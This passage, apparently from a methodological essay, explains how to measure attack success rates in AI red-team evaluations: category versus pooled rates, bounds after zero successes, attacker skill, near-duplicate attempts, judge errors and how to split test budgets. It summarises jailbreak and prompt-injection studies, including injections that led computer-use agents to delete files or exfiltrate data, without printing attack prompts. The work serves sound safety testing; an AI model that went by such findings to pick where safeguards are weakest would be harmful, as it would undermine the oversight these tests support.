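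The table shows how both averages respond when the target changes in one category and the attacker repeats the same mix of attempts.

| Change to the target | A | B | C | Pooled rate | Equally weighted rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 10% | 0% | 54.8% | 23.3% |
| Developer repairs A | 5% | 10% | 0% | 5.3% | 5.0% |
| Developer repairs B | 60% | 0% | 0% | 54.0% | 20.0% |
| C becomes much worse | 60% | 10% | 50% | 55.8% | 40.0% |

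Fixing only category A cuts the pooled rate by 90%, even though B and C are unchanged. Removing every failure in B lowers the pooled rate by less than one percentage point. If the target began to fail half the time in C, the pooled rate would rise by one point, which most readers would attribute to noise. The equally weighted rate responds to changes in C, but it also drops sharply when the developer fixes A, so it can't replace the separate category rates.

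Retraining the attacker adds another distortion. Suppose that after the repair the attacker shifts to B, making 800 attempts there and 100 in each of the other categories. The pooled rate rises from 5.3% to 8.5%, so the target seems to have got worse even though only the attacker has changed.

### What the rate is meant to measure

Chouldechova and colleagues argue that a success rate estimates an underlying probability. To define that probability, a tester must specify a distribution of goals, the criterion for success, and the conditions of the attack, such as the attacker's resources and its access to the target. Two rates can be compared only if the underlying probabilities are worth comparing and the test measures them validly. The researchers liken ignoring these requirements to comparing one treatment's two-year survival rate with another's three-year rate, an error that more patients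 would not fix.

By this standard, the 54.8% estimates the success rate for a population of attackers who pursue A nine times out of ten. That mix is a by-product of how the attacker learned, and it would be sensible only if real misuse followed the same pattern. The 23.3% explicitly weights the three categories equally, but that isn't necessarily more realistic. If records showed that 20% of harmful requests concerned A, 30% B and 50% C, the same category rates would give an overall success rate of 15%.

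Comparing A with B can also mislead, because the goals in one category may be much milder than those in the other. Chouldechova and colleagues tested Llama 2 with 160 requests from another study, ten for each of 16 categories. In that study, some categories had success rates of 80% to 94% without any attack technique. One was adult content, whose prompts included a question about how paid subscriptions to adult websites work. Of the ten prompts on political activities, only one clearly asked for something OpenAI's policy prohibited, while seven were borderline and two were clearly allowed.

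A trained attacker can cause the same problem without a badly written prompt set. If its reward depends only on the judge's verdict, it has an incentive to settle on the mildest requests in A that the judge still counts as successes. Part of the 60% would then be due to the mildness of the requests.

Chouldechova and colleagues accept comparisons between categories in some cases, such as when the goals in each category match the distribution of harmful requests from real users. A difference then shows which harm the system produces more readily in ordinary use. That distribution may still be the wrong one for a rare and severe harm, where a developer cares more about the most capable person making a request than about the average request.

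### Zero successes in twenty attempts

If the true success rate in category C is p, then 20 independent attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^20. This probability is 5% when p is 13.9%, so 20 failures in 20 attempts are compatible with a true rate of up to about 14% at 95% confidence. At a true rate of 12%, all 20 attempts would fail about 8% of the time.

The target could therefore be weaker in C than in B, where the measured rate is 10%. If the eight successes had fallen at random among the 100 attempts in B and C, all eight would have been in B 16% of the time, so the data don't establish which category is safer.

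The upper limit is approximately 3 divided by the number of attempts (the rule of three), which gives 15% for 20 attempts and 0.33% for 900. The collapsed attacker therefore made enough attempts to establish a very low success rate, but in a category where 60% of them succeeded.

Uncertainty about the rate in category C hardly affects the pooled rate. If the true rate in C were 14%, the pooled rate would rise only from 54.8% to 55.1%, while the equally weighted rate would rise from 23.3% to 28%. A narrow error range around the pooled rate therefore doesn't show that the test covered every category well.

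*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) uses a likelihood ratio to measure how far a result like C's should change a reader's mind. The ratio compares how probable the result is under two hypotheses about the target. If the hypotheses are true attack success rates of 12% and 6%, twenty failed attacks with no successes are 3.7 times as likely under the lower rate, which is moderate evidence for it. If the hypotheses are 1% and 0.5%, the ratio is only 1.1, and the same result should barely change the reader's mind.

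More attempts help, but the number needed grows quickly as the harm becomes rarer. According to Kaur, it takes 138 independent prompts with no failures to double the odds in favour of a 0.5% failure rate over a 1% rate. For rates a hundred times lower, it takes 13,862. A benchmark of 520 prompts with no failures is strong evidence for 0.5% over 1%, with a ratio of nearly 14 to 1, but the ratio for 0.05% over 0.1% is only 1.3 to 1.

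Kaur uses these figures to argue against dismissing null results altogether, and the argument holds for common harms. The likelihood ratio depends on which failure rates the tester compares. It favors a 6% failure rate in C over a 12% rate by a factor of 3.7, but favors a rate of zero over 12% by a factor of about 13. A tester who quotes a likelihood ratio should therefore give both rates.

### An attacker with little practice

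The 14% limit applies only to this attacker's success rate in C, and a better attacker might exceed it. A collapsed attacker has had very little practice in C, so its failures may be due more to its lack of skill there than to the target's robustness.

Kaur's method can take this into account. Let q₁ be the attacker's success rate in C against a target that is weak there, and q₀ its success rate against a target that is acceptably safe. After n failures, the odds shift towards the safe target by a factor of ((1 − q₀)/(1 − q₁))^n. Here are two invented attackers, each with 20 failures:

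| Attacker | Success against a weak target | Success against a safe target | Shift in the odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practised in C | 40% | 1% | about 22,000 to 1 |
| Unpractised in C | 2% | 1% | 1.2 to 1 |

The two test reports would look identical, with zero successes in 20 attempts. To tell them apart, a tester needs a positive control, a model already known to fail in C. If the attacker can't break that model either, its failures against the real target are very little evidence that the target is safe in C. Kaur notes that laboratories routinely build such reference models but almost never publish the attacker's success rate against them.

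An attacker with a high success rate can still provide little information when it fails. If it breaks 90% of weak targets and 85% of safe ones, one failure multiplies the odds that a target is safe by only 1.5, because the attacker fails almost as rarely on safe targets as on weak ones. If it broke only 10% of safe targets, one failure would multiply those odds by nine.

*AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) shows how much an attacker's skill can change the results for the same target. For FAR.AI, a research organisation, the researchers built attacks by combining known jailbreak techniques. They drew 1,000 combinations at random, and an experienced red-teamer put together another 500. The tests covered five domains, including biological and cyber threats. An attack counted as universal if it worked on at least 75% of the goals in a domain.

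| Target | Universal among 1,000 random attacks | Universal among 500 expert attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 (6.3%) | 385 (77%) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 (1.8%) | 231 (46%) |

The two sets of attacks had very different success rates, but they ranked the ten combinations of these two models and five domains similarly, with a rank correlation of 0.93. So a weak attacker might still rank categories correctly. But neither set of attacks was designed for a particular domain, whereas a collapsed attacker is much more skilled in A than in C, and that unevenness can make the ranking wrong too.

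Neither set contained a universal attack on Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. Timm and colleagues report this result as a minimum cost of finding one with their method, and say the real cost could be far higher. Reporting a minimum cost is more informative than reporting zero universal attacks, because readers can see how hard the testers looked.

### Near-duplicate attempts

Category A has far more attempts than C, but many of them may be near-duplicates, because a collapsed attacker often repeats itself. A hundred rewordings of one request provide less information than a hundred different requests.

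Statisticians correct for this with an effective sample size. Suppose each attempt's outcome is 1 or 0, with variance σ². For n independent attempts, the variance of the success rate is σ²/n. Now suppose that the attempts come in groups of m near-duplicates, and that outcomes within a group have correlation ρ. Each attempt has m − 1 partners, and each pairing adds a covariance of ρσ² to the variance of the total. The variance of the total is therefore nσ² + n(m − 1)ρσ², and dividing by n² gives the variance of the success rate:

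(σ²/n) · (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

An independent sample would have the same variance if its size were

n_eff = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

If the 900 attempts in A are 30 requests with 30 rewordings each, and ρ is 0.5, the effective sample size is 900/15.5, or about 58. The range for A's success rate widens from 57%–63% to about 47%–72%. Even a mild correlation (ρ = 0.1) reduces the effective sample size to about 231.

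Near-duplicates can distort estimates more in a category with few attempts. Suppose the 20 attempts in C were four requests, each worded five ways, and that all five versions of a request always succeed or fail together. The attacker has then made only four independent attempts, and the upper limit on the true rate rises from 14% to 53%. For less extreme cases, Kaur warns against putting the effective sample size into the formula for zero successes, because the correction is only an approximation based on variance. A beta-binomial model, which lets the success rate vary between groups, is more reliable.

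The effective sample size depends on how often related attempts succeed or fail together, so testers need to estimate the correlation from outcomes, not from how similar the prompts look. *PHANTOM* (2026), a dataset of attacks on models that accept images, has nearly 30,000 attacks built from 7,826 distinct harmful intents, or about four per intent. Its redundancy check groups prompts with similar text but excludes a type of attack that hides the harmful request in the image. Those attacks share a text template, so the check would have rated them almost 100% similar even if their images differed.

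Confusion about the unit of analysis can also hide the problem. Kaur cites Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, which reports that the model gave a response judged more harmful than a fixed refusal on four of 328 prompts. This implies a true rate per prompt between 0.33% and 3.09%. But the testers sampled five responses to each prompt, and the card doesn't report how many of the 1,640 responses were harmful, so readers can't calculate the rate per response, which is closer to what users experience.

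Trials are even harder to count when the attacker adapts. If a person makes a hundred attempts and bases each one on the reply to the last, Kaur counts the series as one trial. By contrast, each sample from a frozen attacker is a separate draw from the same policy. These samples can establish how often that attacker succeeds in C, but not how often an attacker from another training run would.

### Judges that err more in some categories

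The measured success rate also depends on the judge's mistakes. If α is the true success rate, Chouldechova and colleagues give the expected measured rate as

TPR · α + FPR · (1 − α)

where TPR, the true-positive rate, is the share of real successes that the judge recognises, and FPR, the false-positive rate, is the share of failed attempts that it wrongly counts as successes.

Suppose the judge recognises every real success but counts 8% of failures as successes in every category. In the easy category, A, a measured success rate of 60% then corresponds to a true rate of 56.5%, so 94% of the recorded successes are real. In the harder category, B, a measured rate of 10% corresponds to a true rate of 2.2%, and 78% of the recorded successes are judge errors. The same judge leniency therefore distorts the estimate for the harder category much more.

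Real judges aren't equally lenient in every category. Timm and colleagues compared their automated judge with human labels on 600 responses. The judge wrongly flagged 7.6% of failed attacks in the chemical domain and less than 3% in each of the others. It missed 33% of real successes in biology but only 11.4% in cyber. If 30% of attacks truly succeeded in both biology and cyber, the judge would correctly flag about 20% of attacks as successes in biology and 27% in cyber, so biology would look safer. These error rates are uncertain. A preliminary breakdown had only 61 real successes in biology, which leaves a range of 24% to 47% for the share missed.

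The judge's misses also weaken the conclusion about C. If the judge overlooks a third of real successes, zero recorded successes in 20 attempts are consistent with a true rate of up to 21% instead of 14%.

Wan and colleagues found that OpenAI's moderation classifier both flagged failed attacks and missed successful ones. It flagged 34 of Llama 3's responses that their annotator had not counted as successes. At least 32 of these seem to have been refusals, mostly of requests about bombs or other weapons. The classifier also missed most of the misinformation successes. A tester who relied on it would conclude that the target was weak on weapons and strong on misinformation, when the difference came largely from the classifier. HarmBench's classifier missed 16 of the 26 successes on Llama 3, and 14 of those were answers to misinformation requests.

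The eight judges in that comparison agreed on 928 of 1,040 responses, but 39 of the 48 successes that the annotator marked were among the 112 responses on which the judges disagreed. High overall agreement mostly reflects easy refusals, so it is little evidence of how reliably the judges score the cases that determine the success rate.

Some disagreements come from different definitions of success rather than mistakes. Wan and colleagues distinguish a response that does what the request asked from one that could cause harm. Under their annotation rules, a response about weapons or hacking only has to give the steps, even if they wouldn't work, while fake news has to be plausible enough to do harm. These rules are reasonable, but they mean that a 10% success rate in one category isn't equivalent to 10% in another. Of the 76 papers in the review, 23 gave no definition of harm and only five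 developed their own. The cut-off also matters. On one set of scores from 1 to 5, counting a 3 or higher as a success gave a rate of 4.6%, while counting only a 5 gave 1.3%. The human labels came from a single annotator, so they are only a reference point.

Judge errors accumulate where the attacker makes the most attempts. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of refusals as successes, 300 refused attempts at one goal have a 95% chance of producing at least one false success. These errors would inflate the per-goal success rate in category A, which has 900 attempts, but barely change it in category C.

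*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared attack methods, including Best-of-N, which makes up to 10,000 attempts at a request and counts as successful if the judge flags any of them. In one comparison, Best-of-N had the highest reported success rate, but the lowest after the researchers multiplied each method's rate by the share of its flagged responses that human labellers considered harmful. Judge accuracy also varied between harm categories.

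The title refers to the finding that four judges did little better than chance on average. That result applies to difficult cases, because the labelled set contained only responses that another judge had already flagged. On an ordinary test full of plain refusals, the judges would probably have scored much better. But the finding still matters for success rates, because flagged responses are the ones recorded as successes.

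### Fifty cases in seven categories

*SIR* (Xiong, Chen and colleagues, 2026) provides a real example of thin categories. The researchers tested prompt injections against three computer-use agents, which are models that operate a computer through its screen, mouse and keyboard. They made up to ten attempts at each of 50 cases. The table gives the number of cases in which the attack succeeded.

| Category | Cases | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.8 | Gemini 3.5 Flash |
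|---|---|---|---|---|
| Service disruption | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| File deletion | 14 | 7 | 5 | 4 |
| File tampering | 10 | 7 | 2 | 3 |
| Permission change | 6 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Data exfiltration | 10 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Artifact planting | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Resource exhaustion | 4 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| All | 50 | 27 (54%) | 12 (24%) | 14 (28%) |

Xiong and colleagues point out that changing one outcome would move the rate in each of the three smallest categories by 25 to 50 percentage points. On Claude Opus 4.8, three successes in four service disruption cases are compatible with a true rate anywhere from 19% to 99%. The zero success rate for permission changes is compatible with a true rate of up to 39%, and the zero success rate for artifact planting with one of up to 78%. A chart of these percentages would make the agent look completely safe in two categories, based on eight cases in total.

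Weighting the categories equally makes the distortion worse here. Gemini 3.5 Flash is four points more vulnerable than Claude Opus 4.8 by overall rate (28% versus 24%). Averaging the seven category rates instead gives 33.6% and 23.7%, a gap of about ten points. A single artifact planting case accounts for about seven of those points, because it is one of two cases in its category and each category makes up a seventh of the average.

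Some of the pattern may be real. Service disruption had the highest success rate on all three agents, and data exfiltration, which had ten cases, had a low rate on all three. But every agent was tested on the same four service disruption cases, so the agreement between agents can't establish whether service disruption is easy in general or those four cases happened to be easy.

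## Planning a test whose per-category figures can be trusted

A test with 50 cases is too small to give reliable rates for seven categories, and even a larger test won't unless the tester decides beforehand how to divide the cases among them. The steps below are in order because a later step can't fix a mistake in an earlier one.

| Step | Reason | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Fix the category list and define what each figure estimates | Definitions chosen afterwards can be fitted to the results | Someone merges, splits or redefines categories after seeing the results |
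| 2. Give every category a minimum search budget | An unpractised attacker fails against weak targets too | The attacker can't break a model known to fail in that category |
| 3. Freeze the attacker and measure on fresh attempts, with a minimum number per category | Attacks kept because they worked once look better than they are | Someone adjusts the attacker after seeing the measurements |
| 4. Check judge labels in every category | Judges make more mistakes in some categories than in others | The checked sample contains no harmful answers, so the share missed is unknown |
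| 5. Run a second, different attacker where the target looks safe | The first attacker may simply be bad at that harm | The second attacker succeeds |
| 6. Average the categories only for a stated mix of use | The mix of attempts is not the mix of real requests | An overall rate covers a category with no attempts |

### Defining each figure

For each category, the tester writes down what counts as a success, whether the rate is per attempt or per goal, where the goals come from and what failure rate would be acceptable. Kaur recommends registering such choices before testing. Chouldechova and colleagues warn that mistakes in these definitions often can't be corrected later unless the tester logged the experiment in great detail.

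Testing for severe harms takes more attempts. Suppose that deploying an unsafe model would be 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay, and that the tester starts out thinking the target is equally likely to be safe or unsafe. By Kaur's calculation, a test without failures must shift the odds towards safe by a factor of 100 to justify deployment. That takes 915 independent attempts if a safe target fails 0.5% of the time and an unsafe one 1%, and 9,204 if the rates are 0.05% and 0.1%.

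A longer category list requires more attempts. *AutoRedTeamer* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2025) started from 314 narrow risk categories but plotted success rates for 43 broader groups. At 300 attempts per category, the narrow list would take 94,200 attempts and the broad one 12,900. A tester who only has enough attempts for the broad list should still spread them over the narrow categories within each group, or some of those categories may get none.

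The tester should also send each request without an attack. Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) did this with eight open models in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, and the share of unsafe responses rose from 11.08% without an attack to 18.65% with one. Three of the models gave fewer unsafe responses under attack. Maple and colleagues suggest that these models may be robust, may have misunderstood the disguised requests, or may have refused anything that looked like a jailbreak. If a category shows fewer unsafe responses under attack, the tester should check that the attacks still convey the original request.

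### A minimum budget for search

Adaptive search programs save effort by running fewer tests on scenarios that don't seem to fail. *Risk-Aware Adaptive Evaluation* (2026) compares ways of allocating tests across 70 scenarios, 24 of which never fail. Out of 200 tests, uniform sampling used about 69 on those 24 scenarios, while the paper's risk-aware method used about nine. The risk-aware method finds failures efficiently, but nine tests are too few to establish that 24 scenarios are safe.

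A tester can keep most of this efficiency by dividing part of the search budget equally and letting the program allocate the rest. With 30,000 search attempts and three categories, each category could get 5,000 regardless of results, and the program could allocate the other 15,000. If attempts vary a lot in length, dividing the budget by computation is fairer than dividing it by number of attempts.

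An attacker given the same budget in every category may still be better at some than others, so the tester also needs a positive control for each category. If the attacker's success rate against the control is still rising when the budget runs out, the category needs more search. If the rate stays near zero, a specialist attacker may do better.

### Dividing 900 attempts

Suppose the tester can run 900 attempts for measurement and expects success rates of about 60% for privacy, 10% for fraud and 1% for election falsehoods. An equal split would give each category 300 attempts.

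Neyman allocation, a standard method in survey statistics, instead minimises the error of the overall average. *TS-Neyman* (Morikawa, Pervin and Kim, 2026) explains the method by adding one attempt at a time. A category with weight w, standard deviation σ and n attempts contributes w²σ²/n to the variance of the average, and one more attempt lowers that contribution by w²σ²/(n(n + 1)). Giving each new attempt to the category with the largest reduction makes the numbers of attempts roughly proportional to wσ.

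When each result is either 1 or 0, the standard deviation is √(p(1 − p)), where p is the success rate. That gives 0.490 for privacy, 0.300 for fraud and 0.099 for elections, which add up to 0.889. With equal weights, privacy gets 900 × 0.490/0.889, or about 496 attempts, fraud gets about 304 and elections about 101. (They add up to 901 because of rounding.)

| Division | Privacy | Fraud | Elections | Standard error of the average | Upper limit for elections after no successes |
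|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 300 | 300 | 300 | 1.12 points | 1.0% |
| Neyman | 496 | 304 | 101 | 0.99 points | 2.9% |
| Most to elections | 200 | 200 | 500 | 1.36 points | 0.6% |

Neyman allocation makes the average slightly more precise, but it gives the fewest attempts to elections, where the tester needs to show that the rate is very low. The gain can be small in real evaluations too. In *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation* (2026), a Neyman-type rule cut the mean squared error to 83.7% of that from uniform sampling, while equal allocation cut it to 90.9%.

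The zero-success bound gives a limit of 1% or less when 0.99^n is at most 5%, where n is the number of attempts. This requires n to be at least ln 0.05/ln 0.99 = 298.1, so the tester needs 299 attempts without a success.

If one attempt succeeds, the tester needs 473 attempts rather than 300 to show a limit of 1%, and even a fairly safe target will sometimes allow a success. If the true rate for elections is 0.1%, all 300 attempts fail only 74% of the time. With 500 attempts, the limit stays below 1% even after one success, and the same target has a 91% chance of allowing at most one. If the true rate is 1%, as the tester expected, 300 attempts will produce three successes on average, and the tester will rarely be able to show a limit of 1%.

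Neyman allocation also depends on standard deviations that are unknown in advance. *Position* (2025), a paper on the theory of AI evaluation, proposes estimating them from a first round of samples. But if the true success rate for elections is 1%, a first round of 20 attempts would produce no successes 82% of the time. The estimated standard deviation would then be zero, so the formula would give elections no further attempts. Morikawa and colleagues found that such two-stage rules can do more than ten times worse when the first round is small. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) guards against this by setting a floor for the estimated variance and a minimum number of samples for each group.

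### Fresh attempts from a frozen attacker

Search results overstate how well attacks work because the program keeps the ones that happened to succeed. Suppose 1,000 attacks each work 10% of the time and the program tries each once. About 100 will succeed and enter the collection with a recorded success rate of 100%, but only about ten of those will work on the next try.

The tester should therefore stop all training before measurement, then have the attacker write new prompts for goals that the search didn't use. *AILuminate* similarly separates its fixed prompts into a practice set and an official set, each with 1,000 prompts per category drawn at random from the same pool. The official set determines the grades and stays confidential, and MLCommons holds further prompts in reserve to detect overfitting. If a tester uses the measurements to improve the attacker, those attempts become part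 of the search, and the next measurement needs a new batch.

Attacks found during the search are still useful as examples of failure if they work again. *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) reports a separate reproducibility rate, the share of discovered vulnerabilities that independent trials can trigger again.

### Checking the judge

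A judge's overall error rate can hide a much higher error rate in one category. In *MultiTurnPSB* (2026), a study of medical AI safety, one classifier missed 5.4% of harmful queries overall but 27.5% of those in the misinformation category.

People should check responses that the judge passed as well as those it flagged. The labels in *A Coin Flip for Safety* cover only flagged responses, so they can't be used to estimate how many harmful answers the judge missed. For *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* (2025), two experts read a sample of 270 responses and found 26 harmful ones that the judge had passed. The paper says the judge missed one in ten violations, but 26 is 9.6% of all 270 responses. The paper's reported precision implies about 195 real violations, of which the judge missed about 13%. Of the roughly 90 responses that the judge passed, about 29% were harmful.

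Estimating these errors for each category takes many labels. *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (2026) used 200 human-checked responses and reports that most categories had too few for reliable estimates. If the judge misses five of the 50 harmful answers in a category's sample, the true share missed could still be anywhere from 3% to 22%. *Structured Visual Narratives Undermine Safety Alignment in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) describes a more thorough check, in which eight annotators labelled 2,869 responses covering every combination of model, attack type and harm category.

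The annotators need to read whole responses. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), by Nicola Franco of the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence, reports that about a fifth of the responses in a small sample of confirmed successes opened like a refusal or educational material. Most of those then supplied the requested content.

A category with no recorded successes needs the most checking. Suppose people read 100 of the 300 elections responses and find nothing harmful. At 95% confidence, as many as seven of the 200 unread responses could still be harmful, which would put the success rate at 2.3%, above a claimed limit of 1%. So the tester should have people read all 300. The tester can also estimate how often the judge misses harmful answers in this category by having the judge label harmful answers from the positive control.

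If the judge's error rates are known, the tester can correct the measured rate m by rearranging Chouldechova and colleagues' formula:

α = (m − FPR)/(TPR − FPR)

With a measured rate of 10%, a true-positive rate of 90% and a false-positive rate of 2%, the corrected rate is 9.1%. If the judge can't handle some kind of attack at all, the tester should leave those results out and say so. Maple and colleagues did this with one of their twelve attacks.

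### A second attacker

In Zhou and colleagues' tests of Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 240 HarmBench requests, the success rate depended heavily on the attacker. Rainbow Teaming succeeded on 0% of requests, three other adaptive attackers on 2% to 5%, and AutoRedTeamer, which combines attacks from a growing library, on 28%. A tester who had run only Rainbow Teaming and recorded no successes would have calculated an upper limit of 1.2% on the success rate. Part of AutoRedTeamer's lead may come from extra tries, since it used 12 model calls per request at this stage and Rainbow Teaming used four.

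The second attacker should use a different method. Rerunning the first one with a new random seed would show whether its result was due to chance, but both runs could miss the same attacks. For example, a tester who began with a trained attacker could add an evolutionary search. If the second attacker succeeds more often, its rate becomes the figure for the category.

If two attackers each fail in all 300 of their attempts, combining the 600 attempts shows only that their average success rate is at most 0.5%. The stronger attacker's rate could still be as high as 1%.

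### Reweighting to a stated mix

A tester who makes the same number of attempts in each category can still compute an overall rate that weights each category's rate by w_k, its share of harmful requests in actual use. If those requests are 5% privacy, 25% fraud and 70% elections, the expected rates give an overall rate of 6.2%, compared with 23.7% under equal weights.

Each attempt in category k counts with weight w_k/n_k, where n_k is the number of attempts in that category. A common category with few attempts can therefore make the overall rate very uncertain. If 20 attempts on elections all fail, the upper limit on their success rate is still 14%, which would add almost ten points to the overall rate.

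If a category has no attempts, the weight w_k/n_k is undefined and the category has no measured rate. Leaving it out and scaling up the other weights amounts to assuming that it fails as often as the others do on average. Suppose 20% of harmful requests fall in an untested category and the tested categories have a combined failure rate of 5%. The true overall rate could then be anywhere from 4% to 24%.

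More generally, Kaur argues that a test without failures sets no limit on harm in real use unless the tester can link the test prompts to the requests people actually make. Kaur knows of no large public collection of real adversarial requests, so most stated mixes of requests will be assumptions. Testers can report the overall rate for several plausible mixes.

### Published designs

AutoRedTeamer begins with broad coverage, but its results for risk categories come from the same process that searches for successful attacks. When a test case keeps failing, the system rewrites it or replaces it with a new one modelled on successful cases. Against a Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters, its cases succeeded 90% of the time, compared with 21% for a fixed set written by people. Because the system had revised its cases until they worked, the 90% isn't an estimate of how often the model fails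 on fresh requests in those categories.

Downey-Webb, Jogunola and Ajao (2025), in *Safeguarding Efficacy in Large Language Models*, used proportional stratified sampling to draw 200 prompts per attack type from a benchmark of about 21,000 questions in six categories. If a dataset has N questions, N_h of them in category h, a sample of n contains n × N_h/N questions from that category. The sample therefore keeps the dataset's mix of categories, which may differ from the mix in real requests, and small categories get few prompts.

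Their category analysis used only seven prompts per category, which they acknowledge as a limitation. The attack success rates are multiples of 3.57%, or 1 in 28, as they would be with seven prompts and four attack types. Llama 2's rate was 0% in three categories, which they call "complete resistance". But no successes in 28 attempts is compatible with a true rate of up to 10%, or up to 35% if all four attacks on a prompt tend to fail together. GPT-4's rate of 21.4% for malicious use would be six successes in 28, which is compatible with a true rate anywhere from 8% to 41%. Agreement between their judge and human labels ranged from 20% to 100% across combinations of model and attack.

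Franco's test has far more requests, with 7,826 harmful intents in ten categories and 55 subcategories. The subcategories range from 28 to 599 intents because their sizes follow the distribution of documented harms. If each intent were tried once and none succeeded, the upper limit on the success rate could be 10% for the smallest subcategory and 0.5% for the largest. Equally low rates in two subcategories may therefore be based on very different amounts of evidence.

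A software bug ended one of Franco's attack campaigns early, so it never reached five of the ten categories. The results table correctly marks these as untested instead of giving them a rate of zero. Franco calls both the number of successes and the success rate from this campaign lower bounds. The number is a lower bound, but the rate could have risen or fallen if the campaign had reached the other categories. A panel of five judge models confirmed the successes. It saw only responses that an earlier scorer had flagged, so it could remove false alarms but not recover missed harms.

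The table compares the smallest category in each of the four designs with fixed requests. The last column assumes one independent attempt per request.

| Design | Categories | How requests are divided | Requests in the smallest category | Upper limit after no successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *AILuminate* | 12 | Equally | 1,000 | 0.3% |
| Maple and colleagues | 11 | Equally | 24 | 12% |
| Franco | 55 subcategories | By documented harms | 28 | 10% |
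| Downey-Webb and colleagues | 6 | Seven each in the category analysis | 7 | 35% |

Maple and colleagues give each category an equal share of requests, which prevents any category from being neglected, but 24 requests per category are too few to show that a failure rate is low. Applying eleven attacks to each request would give 264 attempts per category, but these would still cover only 24 different requests.

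### A model report

Kaur reviewed nine public documents from frontier developers and found only one result that gave exact numbers for both harmful outcomes and trials. Kaur proposes a form with 22 fields per category. The shorter version below uses invented results and divides 300 attempts equally among the categories.

The table gives 95% confidence intervals, before any correction for judge error. The intervals for privacy and fraud account for near-duplicate attacks by assuming a correlation of 0.5 within each group of near-duplicates. The judge columns are based on human checks of the target's answers, plus harmful answers from the positive control. The first attacker had no successes on elections, so a second attacker tested that category, and the table reports its six successes instead. The table includes defamation to show that nobody tested it.

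| Category | Attempts | Distinct attacks | Successes | Interval | Search attempts | Harmful answers the judge missed | Harmless answers it flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy | 300 | 60 | 180 | 50% to 69% | 5,500 | 4 of 80 | 3 of 60 |
| Fraud | 300 | 150 | 30 | 7% to 15% | 9,000 | 5 of 50 | 2 of 100 |
| Elections, first attacker | 300 | 300 | 0 | 0% to 1.0% | 15,500 | 6 of 50 | 0 of 300 |
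| Elections, second attacker | 300 | 300 | 6 | 0.7% to 4.3% | 10,000 | 7 of 50 | 0 of 294 |
| Defamation | 0 | 0 | – | 0% to 100% | 0 | – | – |
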